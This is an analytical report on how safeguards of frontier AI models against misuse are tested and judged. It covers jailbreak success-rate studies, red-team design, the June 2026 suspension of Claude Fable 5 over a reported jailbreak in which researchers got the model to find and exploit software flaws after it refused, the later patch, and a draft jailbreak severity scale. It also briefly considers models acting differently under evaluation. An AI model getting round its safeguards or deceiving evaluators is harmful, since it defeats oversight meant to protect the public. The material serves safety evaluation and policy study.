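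FAR.AI's announcement says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, but the technical report gives $58 as the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one field. In biology, the red-teamer's 500 combinations produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, although they had produced ten for the previous version. The results are strong evidence of weak protection in the other fields, but they provide little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop a novice who wants a biological weapon.

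Timm and colleagues also didn't check directly whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone complete an attack. Their universal jailbreak is therefore easier to achieve than the one in the safety case, which must give answers as good as an unguarded model's. But they may also have missed some jailbreaks, because they left out attacks that learn from a model's responses. These attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models but require far more resources. Their automatic grader also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked.

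### What Cisco's tests measured

The Next Web's July 2026 article on Cisco's tests, cited earlier, also reports that the researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges. But the article's success rates of 8% to 88% match the range in a broader report Cisco published in May, so they probably aren't rates for biological weapons questions.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models with 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several messages. Success rates ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for one version of Grok 4.1 Fast. The attacks covered many kinds of harm, including murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. They chose prompts for their difficulty and tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add.

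The most useful result for a safety case is the effect of persistence. Single messages succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 2.19% of the time, while the longer attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. A developer that tested only single messages would have greatly underestimated what a persistent misuser could do with these two models. However, all three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than single messages.

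Conley and Chang also found that the success rate of longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 88.30% to 43.47% when they turned on its reasoning mode. A safety case for one configuration of a model may therefore not hold for another.

A developer couldn't put any of these percentages directly into the uplift model, whose input is the time an attacker spends getting a series of useful answers. An 11% success rate might mean that one attack in nine works on every subject, or that all attacks work on one subject in nine. The first would be much worse, because an attacker who found the working attack could use it throughout a project.

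### AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards

Hours, dollars and percentages mean little until the developer has said what the safeguards are supposed to achieve. Seven hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user and a trivial one for a team that has set aside two years. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* therefore proposes a plan with five steps, which Clymer and colleagues follow:

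1. State the requirement, including the attacker and the harm that the safeguards have to prevent.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence of how well they work, for example through red-teaming.
4. Plan how to keep assessing them after release.
5. Argue whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The tests by FAR.AI and Cisco contribute to the third step. They compare companies, which a developer's own evaluation usually doesn't do. A developer would still have to connect the results to a particular attacker and explain what it will do when someone finds a new jailbreak.

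AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible way to do this. A developer could also argue that its model is too weak to need safeguards, or help society withstand misuse, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the uplift model, such protection lowers the harm from each successful attack or the chance that an attack succeeds. AISI's staff helped write the safety case, so AISI's support for the method isn't independent.

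### Do red-team members resemble real attackers?

The safety case assumes that red-team members are at least as capable as novices on average and try at least as hard. To make this true, Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer hire people with a record of getting past safeguards, pay them large bonuses for success, and replace those who do much worse than the others. The developer would not give them shares, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass. A public bounty programme would add people with a wider range of methods.

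The test also gives the red team some advantages over a real attacker. Its members can choose the easiest requests, while a real attacker has to solve the problems that the project presents. Red-team members also learn how good each answer is and can keep submitting improved versions, as Anthropic allowed in one of its bounty programmes. A novice attacker, by contrast, may not notice a wrong answer until an experiment fails weeks later.

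These measures are fairly convincing for the average novice, but the worked example shows that a few unusual people can account for most of the risk. Even a well-paid contractor may not find in a month what someone obsessed with an attack would find in two years. Letting red-teamers search for months, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, would help. So would reporting the best red-teamers' results separately, because an average can hide one person who gets past the safeguards in a day.

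The model might also behave differently in tests than it does with real users. Clymer and colleagues argue that models in 2025 couldn't deceive evaluators reliably enough to get through safety testing, and had no plausible reason to help a novice cause a disaster. Developers would have to recheck this judgement for each more capable model.

### How long would attackers keep trying?

The number of attackers and their patience are even harder to establish. A developer can't recruit a representative sample of would-be mass murderers and measure how long they take to give up, so it has to rely on surveys of experts. Records of past attacks could help a little, but they mostly cover people who acted or whom the police caught, and both groups are probably more persistent than those who lost interest.

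Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs and say that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can choose cautious values, and that an uncertain model is generally better than none. Using one at least forces people who disagree about a release to say whether they disagree about the number of attackers, their patience or the strength of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues also warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

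Cautious values are easier to choose for some assumptions than for others. The model assumes that safeguards deter attackers only by taking up their time. This may be cautious, because some people will also give up for fear that the developer will report them. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, even after a universal jailbreak becomes public. This could easily be too optimistic, because news of a working jailbreak might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried.

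A developer could address some of this uncertainty by publishing results for a range of assumptions. In the worked example, it would report that its safeguards pass if 5% of attackers persist for two years and fail if 10% do. Regulators could then see that the decision depends on a number nobody knows, and the developer could look for safeguards that pass in both cases.

### Experts, states and attackers who need few answers

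The case also rests on the claim that the model can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the chosen route, which lets the developer leave experts and states out of the calculation. The claim may be true of a model that can teach beginners but has nothing to offer a specialist. It is much harder to defend for a model that helps working scientists, such as those in Anthropic's threat report.

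Clymer and colleagues say that each threat needs its own analysis, and they don't claim that their case covers every attacker. AISI likewise expects developers to adapt the method to other attackers. A developer could write a second case for expert teams, with different requests, a larger budget and a red team that includes specialists.

Adapting the method would take more than new numbers, though, because evasion time matters much less to experts. Two extra months make little difference to a state laboratory with a five-year programme. An expert may also need only a few answers, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. The safeguards could be meant to allow some of those requests, such as a question about weakening a virus for a vaccine. The red team would then record an evasion time of zero, and the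 developer would have to show that its identity checks and later monitoring can distinguish legitimate scientists from malicious ones.

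## What happened when a reported jailbreak took a model offline?

A safety case can settle a disagreement only if both sides accept the same limit on risk. Anthropic and the US government had no shared limit in June 2026, when they disagreed over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Three days after the model's release, the government restricted who could use it, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone.

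### The safeguards at launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations look for flaws in their own software. The two share one underlying model, but Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because it has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic, the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5's safeguards are meant to stop attackers from using that ability.

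In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. Red teams from the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic itself attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. As with Anthropic's earlier tests, the total hours don't show how long any one tester kept trying.

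According to an Anthropic post on its safeguards, Fable's cyber classifiers distinguish four groups of requests. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers the work of professional testers, including breaking into systems and developing exploits. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other available tools can also find. Benign use includes debugging and installing security updates. The classifiers should block all prohibited and high-risk requests and let benign ones through.

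Most of the safety margin lies in the low-risk group, and Anthropic blocks a large fraction of that group. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for likely harm. If it blocks everything above 60, it misses a harmful request that scores 55. Lowering the threshold to 40 catches that request, but also blocks all harmless requests that score between 40 and 60.

Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. The wider margin should mean that more of the jailbreaks people find are minor.

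### From Amazon's report to the export order

Public claims of a bypass soon appeared, including in the headline of Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. "Jailbroken" could refer to anything from a minor jailbreak to a universal one, so readers can learn little about the danger from such claims.

The claim that reached the White House came from Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws after the model refused a direct request for a security review. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

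Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune account based on interviews with people on several sides. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Politico reported that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

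On Friday 12 June, the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details of the threat.

The order came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg obtained a copy and reported on it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. American export law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered many of Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable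 way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everybody. Its other models stayed online.

### What was the government afraid of?

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the fullest public explanation. In a post that Tom's Hardware summarised, he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly". New Kerala (2026) quotes his main argument, that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and so could hardly say that a jailbreak giving access to it wasn't serious.

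An official also told Axios that the government considered Mythos more dangerous than any other model, and that any model at its level or above would have to go through the administration. Developers set similar capability thresholds for themselves, but here the government decided which model had crossed one.

The threat model behind these statements seems to be a skilled foreign team that uses Fable to attack American systems and has the time and money to look for more jailbreaks. On this view, Amazon's discovery is alarming even if its results were harmless, because it shows that the safeguards keeping the public from the full abilities of Mythos can be bypassed. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. That would be complete static robustness, which many security experts say no current model has.

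The way access returned also fits this threat model. On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 was the less protected model, so releasing it first makes more sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about classifiers. In the letter, Lutnick wrote that his department had assessed "diversion risks", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. In export control, diversion usually means that technology ends up with someone other than its approved user.

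Officials may have known more than they published. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same jailbreak. The evidence for this suspicion is unknown, and Anthropic said officials never raised it. Anthropic's later threat report included no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which counts somewhat against the suspicion, unless the company's monitoring missed the group.

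The jailbreak may also have been only part of the reason for the order. The government and Anthropic had been fighting over military use of Claude since before the launch, and officials were unhappy that a South Korean telecommunications company had received access to Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The order is therefore a poor guide to how the government would treat the same discovery at another company, though none of this shows that officials were insincere about the jailbreak.

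### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic assumes an attacker can choose among many tools, so it considers a jailbreak dangerous only if it provides something the other tools don't. The company tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable found. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model that was already available. On these results, an attacker gained nothing from jailbreaking Fable in this way.

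Anthropic also argued that it had expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, and relied on monitoring to stop anyone who tried to combine them into an attack. It warned that recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She writes in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable repaired the code, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and doesn't think it was a bypass. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to lift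 the order, but Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read the report.

Her account helps explain why the two sides described the same output so differently. A script that checks whether a fix works often has to attempt the attack, so the same script can be seen as either a test or an exploit.

However, the exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report seems to be high-risk under Anthropic's own categories, even if Haiku could write it too. Anthropic classes finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk dual use, but it classes developing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks their automatic generation. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the identification of minor flaws, and its post of 30 June described the exploit code.

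Comparing Fable with other models also has a drawback. If five companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing to what the other four provide. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models. Anthropic's comparison shows only that Fable was a strange model to single out, which doesn't address that worry.

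On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak. The government's position is more reasonable if it is about what a determined state might find next, but Amazon's report offers little evidence on that. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi denies that there was a jailbreak but thinks Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when asked, because a government needs some deference when it declares an emergency.

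### What outsiders can check

The government has never published the order or its reasons, so most of the technical record comes from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department regularly sends exporters private letters of this kind, usually about particular customers, but had never issued one this broad.

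| Claim | Who makes it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The order required a licence for all foreign nationals | Both sides | Journalists saw the letter |
| The jailbreak gave access to Mythos-level abilities | US officials | Very little, because Amazon's report is unpublished |
| Amazon's researchers made ordinary defensive requests | Moussouris | Only her description of the report |
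| Weaker models can find the same flaws | Anthropic | Outsiders could repeat the test if they had the code from the report |
| A China-linked group had used the jailbreak | Unnamed officials | No evidence is public |
| The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts with the technique | Anthropic | Government testers examined it, but have not published their results |

Moussouris is the closest to an independent witness. Anthropic chose her, which is a reason for some caution, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and would risk her reputation by misdescribing a report that the government has. Publishing the report would settle most of the technical dispute, and the risk of doing so now should be small, since Anthropic says that the flaws were minor and already known and that the new classifier blocks the technique.

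### How good was the patch?

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Lutnick's statement that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

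Nineteen days is longer than the one to ten days Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness in its weapons classifiers in. But training the classifier may have taken only a small part of that time, since the company was also negotiating and hasn't said when the classifier was ready. Nobody could use the jailbreak while the model was suspended. A developer can always close the exposure window this way, but in this case ordinary users and defenders lost the model too.

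Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic also says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. If that is true, it matters more than the percentage.

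The figure also covers only the technique in the report. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions, and patches worked less well against altered jailbreaks in Peng and colleagues' tests. According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the safeguards before and after the update and agree that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers already thought highly of the safeguards that the government treated as inadequate in its order.

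It is unclear how much harm the patch prevents. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so if Anthropic's account of the threat is right, the patch leaves an attacker no worse off. The patch is more useful if the government's account is right, because it might also block related methods that could lead to more dangerous results.

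The harm to legitimate users is more certain. Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, if the 99% figure holds, and right about the effect on defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that the safeguards interrupt defensive work and redirect it to weaker models.

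Developers can later stop blocking some of these harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic has since adjusted Fable's separate biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than at launch. Rapid response can also include allowing requests again once the developer can tell them from dangerous ones. That requires someone to count the harmless requests a patch blocks as carefully as the harmful ones.

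### Records and round-the-clock monitoring

Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable conversations for 30 days, a change that it says has hurt its relationships with customers. When staff learn of a jailbreak, they can search these records for earlier uses of it, so someone who used it on Monday can still lose their account after a report arrives on Friday. The search may miss an attacker who stopped more than 30 days before anyone discovered the method.

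Anthropic suspended Fable less than four days after its public release, so every conversation was still well within the 30-day window. The company could have searched all of them for the reported technique. The result would bear directly on the suspicion about a China-linked group, but Anthropic doesn't mention such a search in either of its two posts on the suspension.

Anthropic also announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day, and a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security problems, for jailbreaks of Fable's cyber safeguards. These measures should reduce delays when outside researchers report jailbreaks at night or on weekends. They don't address jailbreaks that nobody reports, and they wouldn't have prevented the dispute in June, because Anthropic already had Amazon's report and disagreed with the government about whether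 the discovery was serious.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so that companies and governments can discuss severity in the same terms. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was missing from the initial group. The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity or CJS, scores each jailbreak on four axes:

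- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

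The assessor adds the four scores and converts the sum to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. One of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). A common textbook example of a database attack rates CJS-0.

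The assessor can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other known ones.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. The table shows the effect of this rule using Log4Shell, the software flaw from the opening section. It gives invented scores for a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw, assuming each axis runs from 0 to 4.

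| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, because no other tool can find the flaw | 0, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | 0, because it finds only this flaw | Not counted |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | Not counted |
| Discoverability | 1 | Not counted |
| **Sum** | **8** | **0, so CJS-0** |

A rating can therefore go out of date. If a developer postpones a difficult fix for long enough, the jailbreak may become harmless by the scale's criteria.

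The zero rule also makes ratings unstable. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in Amazon's report has no capability gain and rates CJS-0. Another assessor might give it 1 point for capability gain because Fable found the flaws a little faster than other models. The other axes would then count too. If the jailbreak got 1 for breadth and, because it is simple, 4 each for ease of weaponization and discoverability, its total would rise from 0 to 10. The government and Anthropic could both use the scale correctly and reach very different ratings.

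Adding the scores can also rank a trivial jailbreak that anyone can use above a powerful one that few people can use. For example, a secret method that gives experts major help with many kinds of attack, but takes great skill to use, might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9, which is less than the 10 in the previous example. Assessors can correct this by raising the powerful jailbreak's rating, but then the result depends on their judgement rather than the calculation.

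### Where the attacker enters the scale

Capability gain accounts for the attacker's expertise in the field, and ease of weaponization accounts for their skill at prompting. Discoverability partly reflects the attacker's contacts, because a method that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores 0, while one on a public forum gets the full score.

The draft has no axis for an attacker's money, time, spare accounts, intent or government backing, or for how many people want to carry out the attack. A jailbreak that takes 500 attempts gets the same low score for ease of weaponization whether the attacker is a student or a state-linked team with thousands of accounts, even though the team could make all 500 attempts in an afternoon.

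Some of these omissions are sensible. Within hours of a report, the developer can test what a jailbreak does, but it usually can't tell who else has the method, so a score that depended on the attacker's identity would be mostly guesswork. It also seems right to leave the user's identity out of a scale for jailbreaks when vetted access can deal with it separately.

But Lutnick's order centred on nationality and foreign military use, and a government cannot use the scale to express that concern or the suspicion about a China-linked group. Actual use by attackers does affect how Anthropic responds, since it promises to begin preliminary measures at once for the most severe jailbreaks and gives active damage to power grids or banks as an example. An assessor could also raise a rating because a dangerous group has the method. It would be clearer to give separate ratings for what the jailbreak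 can do and who is known or suspected to be using it.

Anthropic still calls the scale an early draft and invites criticism. It covers only cyber misuse and leaves out fraud and scams that don't involve malicious software. It would need substantial changes to cover biological weapons, where turning a model's answer into an attack depends much more on laboratory skill than on prompting.
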